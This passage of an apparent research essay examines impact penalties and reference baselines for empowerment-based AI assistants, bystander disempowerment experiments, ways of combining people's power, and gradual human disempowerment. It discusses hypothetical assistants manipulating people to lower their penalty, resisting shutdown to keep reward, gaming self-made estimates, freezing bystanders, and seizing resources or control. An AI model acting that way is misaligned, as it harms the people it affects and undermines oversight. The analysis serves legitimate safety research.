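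Forecasts that assume inaction cause other problems too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a jumping robot cannot use such a forecast to plan its landing, because the forecast assumes it does nothing once it is in the air. They recommend basing the forecast on what the robot would actually do next. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road would always crash within moments if it did nothing, so spilling coffee over the seats does the passengers no harm compared with the forecast crash.

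So a designer wants the assistant to undo some of its effects and leave others alone. Lindner and colleagues separate the effects that are only a means to the task from those that are its purpose. The assistant should close the valve, since it was opened only to test the pipes, but leave the rooms repaired, since that was the purpose of the task. No reference level contains this distinction, so someone has to supply it.

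Vika's post proposes using the task reward to give the assistant a reason to keep the result. The assistant keeps an inaction reference, and the designer rewards it for every step on which the result lasts instead of once on completion. If it gets 2 points for each step with four usable rooms, the assistant comes out 1 point ahead at every step and has no reason to wreck the rooms. If designers can't write such a reward, they can restart the inaction comparison each time the assistant receives a reward, so that the repaired house becomes the new starting point.

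Lindner and colleagues have three objections to the first proposal. A reward large enough to stop the assistant from undoing its work may also make it ignore the harm the work causes. Many tasks have no moment of completion. An assistant that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task and having the assistant leave alone whatever follows from the goal and undo its other effects. They had worked this out only for tasks that end in a definite goal state.

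The stepwise reference remains in use despite these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it with a one-sided penalty because the assistant is then penalized only once for each effect and not at all for inaction. Both are advantages, but neither gives the assistant a reason to close the valve.

### Letting people move the reference

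The fixes so far concern the assistant's own effects. To avoid freezing what people do, a designer could let the reference move whenever people change their own options. In the house, the extension would raise the reference from 2 bits to 3, and combining two rooms would lower it to 1.58. Decay would leave the reference unchanged because nobody chose the decay, so the assistant would still have a reason to repair the rooms. In these cases, this reference gives better answers than any of the three standard ones.

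Avoiding a freeze depends on knowing who caused a change. Suppose the assistant could save heating by closing two rooms. If it closes them itself, it loses a point. If it talks the resident into closing them, the reference falls to 1 bit and the assistant loses nothing, so it has a reason to become persuasive. A designer could close this loophole by counting anything people do under the assistant's influence as the assistant's own effect, but then the assistant has a reason to prevent people from reacting to it at all. Arbital describes an extreme case in which a system edits its programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done if it had never acted. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* concludes that penalizing every departure from what would have happened without the assistant "basically locks us into a particular world-history".

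In ordinary life, no clear line separates these cases. A resident who shuts two rooms after the assistant tells them what the heating costs has made an informed decision, but that is probably not true if the assistant tells them forty times a day.

People could instead set the level themselves, as some recent methods for other purposes allow. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an action for the rate at which it does harm compared with a reference action. A designer can specify the reference action beforehand or take it from an existing policy. For a patient with an early-stage illness, it might be a less invasive treatment than surgery. In reply to Vika's post, Turner similarly suggested training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens and using that as the baseline instead of doing nothing. For the car on the winding road, the baseline would then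 be following the road.

Whoever picks the reference can pick one that suits them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices the side effects of AI agents much as an insurer would, addresses this by writing the reference action into a contract, so the operator cannot change it after seeing the charge. The same rule would stop an assistant's owner from lowering the reference just before closing two rooms.

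However, a fixed contract brings back some of the freezing. Suppose the resident may revise the level only in January and finishes the extension in March. For the next ten months, a two-sided penalty would reward the assistant for demolishing the extension, and a one-sided penalty would not discourage it. Letting the resident revise the level at any time would give the assistant a constant reason to talk them into lowering it. A compromise would be to let people raise the level immediately but lower it only after a delay, which protects gains and gives people time to reconsider.

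Lindner and colleagues suggest instead that a high penalty should prompt the assistant to ask a person. The assistant would then have to ask before demolishing an extension or hiding a sledgehammer. This avoids a lot of freezing without a perfect reference, provided that people understand what the assistant is proposing and the questions are few enough to consider properly.

Being able to ask would also help with improvements that nobody requested. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. A two-sided penalty discourages the controller from using the method, and a one-sided penalty gives it no reason to use it. An assistant that could ask would at least tell someone about the discovery.

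### A reference that only rises

Another way to protect progress is to set the reference at the highest level people have ever had. Once the resident has eight rooms, the reference never drops below 3 bits, and the assistant loses points if the resident's empowerment falls below that. This protects the extension and gives the assistant a reason to make repairs. But it is bad for people who want less. A resident who moves to a cottage with two rooms leaves the assistant 2 bits short of the reference for as long as they live there.

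A reference level that rises with each new record can also turn into slow maximization, even if no designer told the assistant to increase anything. People's options vary for reasons nobody controls, such as good harvests. Suppose they end each year 0.1 bits above or below the level the assistant maintains, with equal probability. A good year sets a new record, which becomes the reference, and the assistant must then raise the normal level to match it. A bad year leaves the reference unchanged, so it rises by 0.05 bits a year on average. At that rate, it is 5 bits higher after a century, and the assistant must provide 32 times as many options as at the start.

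A designer might also build in growth so that the assistant doesn't lock in poverty. If the reference number of options rises by 1% a year, the resident's four rooms must become about eleven after a hundred years. This demands less than an instruction to provide as many rooms as possible, and the assistant might meet it for a long time by ordinary building. Once ordinary building is no longer enough, the assistant has the same incentives as one under the absolute objective, such as to take control of whatever else stands in the way.

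It matters whether the reference can rise without anyone choosing that. If only people's own improvements raise it, the assistant has to preserve what they build but doesn't have to improve on it. As before, this requires distinguishing people's choices from luck and from the assistant's influence.

### An unjust or poor starting point

In a house, a bad reference shuts one resident out of some rooms. A system that affected a whole society would also apply its reference to laws and customs. Suppose a thousand people can enter any of 16 occupations, and the law restricts another thousand to 2. A reform opens all 16 to everyone, and the new competition means the first group can realistically enter only 12. The second group gains 3 bits each, or 3,000 in total, while the first group loses 0.415 bits each, or 415 in total.

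If the assistant uses the starting state as its reference and adds up the penalties for everyone, the reform receives 3,415 penalty points under a two-sided penalty. Under a one-sided penalty it receives 415, because the losses count and the much larger gains don't. Leaving the restrictions in place receives no penalty under either. An inaction reference, which is what would happen if the assistant did nothing, allows the reform if people would have passed it anyway, but it still penalizes the assistant for helping them pass it sooner.

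Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, openly adopt the assumption behind every reference level, that the world is in a good state or heading in a good direction. They draw the line between benefit and harm at the value the world would have with no AI system deployed. In their example, the world is a position on a grid, the designer likes one spot and dislikes another, and earlier human effort has already brought the world close to the good spot. The no-AI value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make.

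Nearly half of the value at the reference is therefore progress that hasn't happened yet. Using a reference doesn't have to mean standing still, because an inaction reference includes everything people would have achieved without the assistant. A starting-state reference excludes all of that future progress.

Marklund and colleagues say the no-AI value could be negative if the world began near the bad spot and people tended to make things worse, but they call such cases contrived. That may be right for the world as a whole, but such conditions are ordinary for a prisoner or a member of the restricted thousand, and an assistant can protect the average while leaving their situation unchanged. A threshold that doesn't depend on history, like Nussbaum's, works better for these people.

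### When doing nothing is a momentous choice

About 150,000 people die every day, or some 55 million a year. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths, though it still favours slower development of powerful AI. A system measured against inaction would get a perfect score for doing nothing, even if it could have prevented these deaths.

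The researchers who proposed these references knew about this problem. In the discussion under the 2020 post, Vika explains that the reference represents what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to keep the assistant from being blamed for events it didn't cause, since an assistant blamed for everything would interfere with everything. On this view, preventing deaths belongs in the assistant's task. A one-sided penalty allows this, because people can ask for a cure and the assistant loses no points for providing one, whereas under a two-sided penalty it would lose points for each survivor.

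This reply works less well once people depend on the assistant. Lindner and colleagues observe that inaction is a safe default for a cleaning robot but disastrous for a system driving on a motorway. Suppose the assistant runs the heating, and in winter only one of the four rooms is habitable without it. The reference under stepwise inaction is then 0 bits. The assistant could lock three of the four rooms without penalty, because the resident would be no worse off than if it stopped working. A stepwise reference therefore protects people less as the assistant becomes more essential. A reference based on the time before the assistant arrived avoids this, because the resident had another way to heat the house then.

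### When nobody can forecast the comparison

Going back that far requires knowing what would have happened since, and Naiff and Goel give an example of how quickly that becomes impossible to know. Lifting a finger disturbs the air, which changes the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so a different person is born. After a few decades, the world with the assistant and the world without it may contain entirely different people.

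If the penalty counts differences of this kind, every action incurs an enormous penalty. According to Lindner and colleagues, the designer must then choose between a λ so large that the assistant does nothing and a λ small enough to let it act, which also lets it do real damage. Better forecasting makes the problem worse because an assistant that can trace more consequences finds more differences. Arbital adds that if the assistant will disturb the whole atmosphere anyway, it has little reason not to arrange the weather to suit its goals.

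Measures of people's options avoid some of this, because they ignore most changes in the weather. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities instead of single histories. The assistant would estimate how likely each outcome is if it acts and if it doesn't, so that disturbances it can't predict average out on both sides.

Averaging creates its own problem, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. Suppose a visitor who enters a room has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The assistant should neither stop the visitor nor break the vase. But if it stops the visitor every time and then breaks the vase itself one time in ten, the vase is as likely to survive as before, so comparing those probabilities gives a penalty of zero. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the outcome with what this particular visitor was going to do. In a simulation, one can find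 that out by rerunning the same chance events, but they say it is unclear how to do so outside a simulation.

Uncertainty about the comparison also lets the assistant make convenient guesses. Suppose that after fifty years people have 3 bits, and honest estimates of what they would have had without the assistant range from 2 to 6 bits. The one-sided penalty could then be anywhere from 0 to 3 points. If the assistant makes the estimate, training that rewards it for high scores will tend to favour low estimates.

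Designers could restart the comparison at intervals to avoid long-range forecasts. Naiff and Goel consider such a limited window a reasonable compromise, because it encourages an assistant to undo its recent effects and leave old ones alone. But after each restart, earlier losses no longer count. If the assistant may lower people's options by 1% between restarts, yearly restarts could leave 37% of them after a century, while restarts every ten years could leave 90%. The longer interval protects people better but requires forecasts ten years ahead.

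### What an imperfect reference still prevents

Defenders of the relative objective can accept most of this and still prefer it, because the penalty is meant to stop the worst outcomes. For that purpose, it matters little whether the reference handles a house extension correctly. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, introduces an interview with Krakovna by explaining that an AI system might take control of the power supply or the world's computers to pursue its objective, and that a penalty on large unnecessary effects could discourage this.

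The arithmetic partly supports them. An error of 1 bit in the reference changes a one-sided penalty by at most λ. In the house, the plausible references ranged from 1 bit to 3. The choice among them affects the results for repairs and extensions, but under any of them the assistant loses at least 1 point for locking the resident in a single room. At larger scales the error is proportionally even smaller. If people have about 20 bits and the reference is wrong by 2, the penalty for reducing them to zero bits is still at least 18 points. The exception is a reference that collapses as people come to depend on the assistant, which is a strong argument against using stepwise inaction for systems that people can't do without.

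Marklund and colleagues distinguish ordinary harm from catastrophe by adding a second reference, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. They measure how far an AI system moves the value from its no-AI level towards this second reference. On their grid the unrelated world is worth 0 and the no-AI world 7.8, so a system that brings the value down to 7 has gone about a tenth of the way, and one that brings it down to 0.8 about nine tenths. A robot that breaks a vase does very little harm on this scale. The definition doesn't show that any penalty will keep a system near the no-AI value, but it does mean that a reference can be somewhat wrong about what people would have had and still separate a bad result from the loss of nearly everything.

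The penalty also has to be strong enough to matter. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values for λ may be so small that a designer who lowers λ in steps skips over it. Overman and Bayati prove limits on how often violations occur under their adjustable λ, which addresses the difficulty of setting λ but not the choice of reference.

How much freezing is acceptable in return depends on what people would otherwise have had. Someone with many options and a reasonable prospect of more gives up little with an assistant that only guards against losses, but that assistant does nothing for a resident who is already locked in one room.

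## Whose empowerment counts, and does humanity's share of power matter?

When several people share a house, an assistant can give one person more options by taking some from another. If it gives one of two residents the only key to the kitchen, that resident can decide when both of them cook, and the other loses free use of the room. An assistant under the absolute objective needs a rule for weighing the gain against the loss, and one under the relative objective needs a rule for whose losses count.

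Shah and colleagues simulated agents that have no such rule. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, and each pendulum acts to maximize its own empowerment. If one has a much stronger motor, it tends to swing upright and hold the weaker one back. In another experiment, 99 members of a flock act to raise the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rises, while the others line up and lose freedom to turn. An assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment may similarly reduce everyone else's freedom.

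### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured what happens to a bystander, meaning a person whom an assistant affects but doesn't serve. They define the bystander's disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later moments counting slightly less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero.

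They also prove when the bystander must lose empowerment. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user and reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least δ each, and takes them η more times than the reference assistant would. If its other actions benefit the bystander by at most ε in total, the bystander loses whenever η × δ > ε. For example, ten extra actions that each remove 0.3 bits outweigh any other benefits below 3 bits. The theorem only adds up gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on what the assistant chooses to do as well as on the layout of the space.

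The experiments used five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, score a point on arrival and receive a new goal. Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to help the user reach a goal. They call the second objective goal inference, but according to the appendix, assistants trained on it observe the user's goal, so wrong guesses don't explain their results. The figures show how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

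| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around and push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. In the last row, the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment maximizer had less reason to do this because its estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random.

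The empowerment maximizer caused some harms of its own. In one layout, where it could push boxes but not pull them, it pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The goal-directed assistant did not do this. In another layout, the empowerment maximizer moved boxes to form a narrow passage and stayed in it until the user headed that way.

The percentages measure how often bystanders lost empowerment, but not how much, because the definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%, so most of these rates don't show that assistants usually leave bystanders worse off than the reference assistant does. The 96% rate clearly does show this. In the case with the 27% rate, the bystander had at least as much empowerment as with the reference assistant in 73 of 100 layouts.

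The measurement also departs from the definition. To estimate empowerment at a given moment, the program has the bystander take one action, then moves everyone, including the assistant, at random until three steps have passed. The estimate therefore reflects where the trained assistant has left the boxes and whether it has frozen the bystander, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

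### Compared with what?

The reference assistant in these experiments acts at random. This matters most in a layout where the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box. The trained assistant left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so moving it would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so leaving the box in place scores worse than the reference.

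Measured against inaction, the same behaviour causes no loss. Inaction can also be the stricter reference, because a random assistant sometimes blocks people who were free. Suppose a random assistant leaves a trapped bystander with 1 bit of empowerment on average and reduces a free bystander from 2 bits to 1.5.

| What the trained assistant does | Bystander's empowerment, in bits | Loss compared with random action | Loss compared with inaction |
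|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a trapped bystander trapped | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly blocks a free bystander | 1.75 | None (a gain of 0.25) | 0.25 |

An inaction reference fits the ordinary idea of harm better in both rows, although it doesn't require an assistant to free someone even when moving one box would do it. A random reference requires some help, but only as much as the bystander would have received by chance. The paper gives no rates for an inaction reference, and they could be higher or lower than the published ones.

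Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

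This is roughly what one would expect from an assistant that now works for two people. Yang and colleagues leave open how much weight each should get, and point out that with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them can do. A less demanding objective would maximize the user's empowerment minus a one-sided penalty for any empowerment bystanders lose compared with inaction. The assistant would not have to help the bystander but would have a reason to stay off the bystander's goal. Yang and colleagues did not test this combination.

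### Combining everyone's power

An assistant that affects a whole population needs a general rule. Heitzig and Potham start from each person's individual power I, which measures how many goals the person can reach and how reliably, and combine these into one score:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum includes everyone, and the parameter ξ (xi) is greater than zero. The more power a person has, the less they add to the sum, and a smaller sum means a higher score. If ξ is 2, someone with 0 bits adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds 1/4, and someone with 10 bits adds about a millionth.

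Most of the requirements behind this formula are the same as those for individual power, but applied to people instead of goals. Each person counts equally, as each goal did, and adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing.

One of two further requirements is also needed. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as the weaker one doesn't overtake the stronger. The second is that some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

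The formula limits how far an assistant may trade one person's last bit of choice for gains to others. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, and the assistant could take one person's bit to give the other k people more power.

- Before the change, the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ).
- After it, the person with 0 bits adds 1. The others still add something above zero, however powerful they become, so the sum is more than 1.

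The change therefore lowers the score whenever (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is at most 1, which means whenever

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

If ξ is 2, no gain to three other people can make up for the loss of one person's last bit. If ξ is 10, the same holds for up to 1,023 other people. For it to hold for everyone else alive, ξ would have to be about 33.

Heitzig and Potham say this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. At ξ = 2, though, the protection is weak when more than three others stand to gain. With four others, the assistant may take the person's last bit if each of the four ends up with more than 2 bits. With a hundred others, it may take that person's only choice if each of the others gains about 0.02 bits, ending up with about 1.02.

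The limit is much higher when the others already have a lot of power, because giving them more reduces the sum very little. If they start with 2 bits each, it takes more than 12 of them to outweigh one person's last bit. If they start with 10 bits each, it takes more than 786,000.

### Sums and floors

Two alternatives are to add up everyone's bits with equal weight or to set a minimum for each person. The table compares them with Heitzig and Potham's score for ξ = 2.

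| Change | Equal-weight sum | Heitzig and Potham's score | Floor of 1 bit for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person falls from 1 bit to 0, and three others rise from 1 to 10 | Better | Worse | Forbidden |
| One person falls from 1 bit to 0, and a hundred others rise from 1 to 1.1 | Better | Better | Forbidden |
| One person falls from 4 bits to 1, and another rises from 4 to 5 | Worse | Worse | Allowed |

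An equal-weight sum takes some account of poverty, since a second room for someone who has one adds as much as sixteen more for someone who has sixteen. But it allows one person to lose any amount if others gain enough. A floor for each person rules out losses that would take someone below it, however many others would gain, but it ignores losses that leave a person above it.

The level of the floor matters too. If each person's floor were their starting level of empowerment, an assistant could not help open restricted occupations to everyone, since those who already had access would lose a little. A uniform floor of 1 bit would allow that reform. Heitzig and Potham's floor applies to the combined score, so it would permit the change in the second row, where one person loses everything and a hundred gain slightly.

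Heitzig and Potham's score combines people's power at each moment and then adds up the moments, so taking turns scores the same as permanent privilege. If one of two people has 2 bits and the other has 0, the score for that moment is the same whoever is ahead, so swapping places every day scores no better than never swapping. Heitzig and Potham also describe an alternative that first works out each person's power over a lifetime and then combines people. With ξ at 2, that version generally gives taking turns a higher score. They chose to combine people first for practical reasons, such as making the objective easier to use in training.

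The formula also creates a problem when the population changes. Each additional person increases the sum, which lowers the score, so every birth counts as a loss unless it makes others more powerful. Two people with 2 bits each have a score of 3, while three have a score of about 2.4. If people who died dropped out of the sum, the assistant could raise the score by letting the least powerful die. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids these problems because its list of people never changes, and they acknowledge that problems of population ethics would arise on a large scale. A designer would have to keep counting the dead as people with no power, and would still need a rule for births.

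### People's share of power

None of these rules accounts for how powerful the AI systems become. Heitzig and Potham say they want to manage the balance of power between people and AI, but their objective measures only human power. A person's options can grow while their influence relative to others shrinks, and the same could happen to humanity relative to AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and votes and consumer choices have less effect. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another, as when companies that no longer need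 workers use their wealth to influence governments.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence falls even if they are getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which people end up worse off. Neither requires an AI system to disobey anyone, since each system may be pursuing the local goal it was given. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have lost influence over the direction of civilization. It calls this loss permanent only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence.

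### What the two objectives would miss

Suppose people have 20 bits and AI systems have 10. Some years later, people have 21 and AI systems have 30. People's options have doubled, and the AI systems' have grown about a millionfold. Under the absolute objective, this is a gain of 1 bit. A one-sided penalty is zero. A two-sided penalty is 1 point because people gained, and it would be the same if the AI systems had gained nothing.

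Both objectives do better when people and AI systems compete to control the same thing, because AI systems' decisions then add noise to the effects of people's actions. Suppose people choose between two budgets each year and always get the one they choose, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment. If AI systems later decide nine budgets out of ten in ways that people can't predict or influence, people get the budget they chose 55% of the time, and their empowerment over the budget falls to about 0.007 bits.

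But the same AI systems might also let people choose among 1,024 products instead of 16. Their empowerment from that choice would rise from 4 bits to 10, so their total would rise from 5 bits to about 10 even though they would have almost no say over the budget. An assistant that maximized the total would favour this exchange, and a one-sided penalty on the total would not discourage it. To account for the loss, the objective must treat control of the budget separately, for example by setting a minimum level for it.

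A reference level has a further problem when many systems cause a loss together. Suppose a hundred companies use assistants to replace their staff, and people lose 5 bits of empowerment as a result. If any one assistant had done nothing, a competitor would have taken that company's customers and the jobs would have disappeared anyway. A reference level based on inaction therefore penalizes none of the assistants. One based on the starting state penalizes every assistant for all 5 bits, although none could have prevented the loss alone.

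People may also lose influence while still appearing to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people still take part in it.

Measures of empowerment can miss this because they count whatever follows from a person's actions as that person's influence. Suppose a resident always goes to the room the assistant suggests, and the assistant suggests each of four rooms equally often. The resident has 2 bits of empowerment. Effective empowerment is also 2 bits, but it falls to zero if the designer counts the suggestion as part of the state. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses how an adviser that optimizes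 something other than human power can erode the kind of human power that Heitzig and Potham measure.

Designers could instead include people's share of power in the objective. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP. Tracking these would help people see a shift coming, but a share is a poor target because it can rise while people lose power. If people's empowerment fell from 21 bits to 15 and AI systems' fell from 30 to 10, the human share of the total would rise from 41% to 60%, although people would have lost about 98% of their options. AI's share of GDP is also an ambiguous sign of influence, since people might own the AI systems or tax what they produce.

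### Whether the share matters in itself

Some critics doubt that it is bad for humanity to hold a smaller share of power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, a client with a good lawyer has less say over each letter but a better chance of winning the case. If this is right, an objective should measure whether people can reach their goals, regardless of how powerful the systems that help them are.

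That works only as long as the systems keep helping. Suppose people's 20 bits depend on AI systems that have a 5% chance each year of permanently ceasing to cooperate, which would leave people with nothing. After fifty years, people can expect to have about 1.5 bits. An assistant with a long enough horizon would take this into account if it predicted the risk, but not if it assumed that AI systems would always cooperate. People's share of power matters here because it affects whether they could take back what they had handed over.

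*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also summarizes three kinds of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024: domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they have the main role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement would be a loss for people who value governing themselves, even if AI systems governed well. A measure of human options captures incapacitation directly, but captures disenfranchisement only if the designer counts the direction of society among the things people might want to control.

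Others question whether the drift would get that far. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Feedback loops in their account only make things worse, whereas Jedlička argues that new technologies have usually provoked conflict and organized resistance that changed their course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that people might be able to respond to these problems as they emerge. It considers AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups more urgent because it may be too late to respond once they become apparent.

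Resistance is likely, but it may become less effective as the drift continues. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. This is a reason to protect particular kinds of influence, such as control over budgets and the ability to switch systems off, while people still have the leverage to insist on it.

A large human share of power could still belong to very few people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not specify how influence is distributed. Heitzig and Potham's score does reflect the distribution. If ten people have 40 bits of power each and a thousand have none, the score is about −10, almost exactly what it would be without the ten.

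## Can human empowerment be measured well enough to steer by?

Whether an assistant should expand people's options, preserve them or keep them above a floor, it needs an estimate of how much control people have. But people may have less control than they could have, and may be wrong about how much they have. Suppose a resident has four rooms, but two of the doors open only if the resident lifts the handle while pushing, and the resident assumes those two are locked. The resident could have 2 bits of control, because they are able to lift a handle. They believe they have 1 bit, and they can exercise only 1 bit because they never try the other two doors. If someone quietly bolts one of the two doors the resident uses, the resident still believes they have 1 bit but can exercise none.

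Empowerment measures the control people could have, including through behaviour that would never occur to them. Effective empowerment measures the control they exert through their usual behaviour, which may be less.

Individual power comes closest to measuring the control people can exercise, since it estimates how likely a person would be to reach each goal if they tried. Heitzig and Potham (2025) give each goal two values. One is the person's own cautious estimate of their chances, which the assistant uses to predict what they will do. The other is the assistant's estimate of how often that behaviour would succeed, and only this counts towards power. If the resident thinks the study is locked, the assistant predicts they will seldom try the door, so both values are low. Explaining the handle raises both, while empowerment stays at 2 bits.

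Believed control can also be measured. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define an AI agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and the observations it anticipates. This is computed inside the agent's own model of the world, so the figure is wrong if the model is wrong. Nobody can read a person's world model this way, so researchers ask people how much control they have, as they did with the Lunar Lander players. An assistant that maximized such ratings could do well by giving people controls that do nothing, such as a disconnected thermostat.

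### A chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is the number of bits an observer learns about which goal a person is pursuing by watching what happens. They prove that

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to outcomes ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose an observer always guesses that the person wanted whichever goal was fulfilled. If people usually get what they want, this guess is usually right, and events that allow good guesses must carry information about the goal. With N possible goals and individual power I, the guess is wrong at most a share P = 1 − 2^I / N of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

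floor = log₂ N − h(P) − P × log₂(N − 1)

where h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P. When P is so high that the observer might as well guess at random, the floor is zero.

If a resident can reach any of four rooms with 90% reliability and the exponent ζ in individual power is 1, then P is 0.1 and the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits.

The other two steps are simpler. A person's goal can affect the world only through their actions, so outcomes can't reveal more about the goal than the actions pass on. The person's actual behaviour also can't carry more information than the capacity. In the four-room example, if each failure is equally likely to put the resident in any of the three wrong rooms, all four quantities equal 1.37 bits.

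The proof of the floor assumes that the person pursues one goal at a time, that all the goals are equally likely, that none is already met and that no course of events fulfils two of them. The proof is also about the assistant's model of the person, so it holds for the real person only as far as that model is accurate.

The guarantee runs in one direction only. The board of useless switches, for example, has high empowerment but reveals nothing about a person's goals.

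### The scrambled interface

A second example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows that revelation can be high when people never succeed. A person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in the same way for either goal. An observer therefore learns 1 bit about the goal 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.9 bits.

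Now someone swaps the wires, and the person carries on as before.

| Interface | Goal revelation, in bits | Success rate | Floor set by individual power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Swapped | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |

An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what the person wanted, because each goal still leads to its own result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of goals and any reshuffling of results among them. No measure that reshuffling leaves unchanged can guarantee that people succeed. This includes empowerment, effective empowerment, and the contrastive estimate of effective empowerment that researchers used to train assistants.

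In practice, someone with two buttons would notice the swap within a few tries and press the other one. The problem is more serious when feedback is slow or hard to interpret, as with a pension fund or a long medical treatment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also measured how closely the quantities agree when there is no scrambling and every outcome is a possible goal. They used the same 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which they had compared empowerment with individual power. The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits.

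The same state scored highest on both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of the environments, and on both revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Random picks would agree only 2% of the time. Most of the disagreements were also minor, since the state with the most revelation ranked on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. This is fairly good agreement, but the rank correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The environments an assistant meets outside a simulation are far larger than these.

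### A bound computed from logs

Individual power depends on what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have, and no log records that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor under revelation from two figures that a log can contain. One is the success rate p, the share of episodes in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing. The other is the average number of goals K that an episode fulfils, intended or not. With N equally likely goals, q = K / N is the chance that an episode fulfils a goal picked at random, and revelation is at least

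p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This floor allows goals to overlap. Suppose there are eight goals, people succeed 90% of the time, and each episode fulfils one goal. Then q is 1/8 and the floor is

0.9 × log₂(7.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.114) ≈ 2.56 − 0.31 = 2.25 bits

out of a possible 3. Other figures for the same eight goals give these results:

| Success rate | Goals fulfilled per episode | Revelation, at least, in bits |
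|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.19 |

In the second row, success is weaker evidence of what people wanted, because more goals are fulfilled by accident. The floor rises again in the last row, where people do worse than chance, because reliable failure is also informative. Anyone using this floor should therefore also check the success rate.

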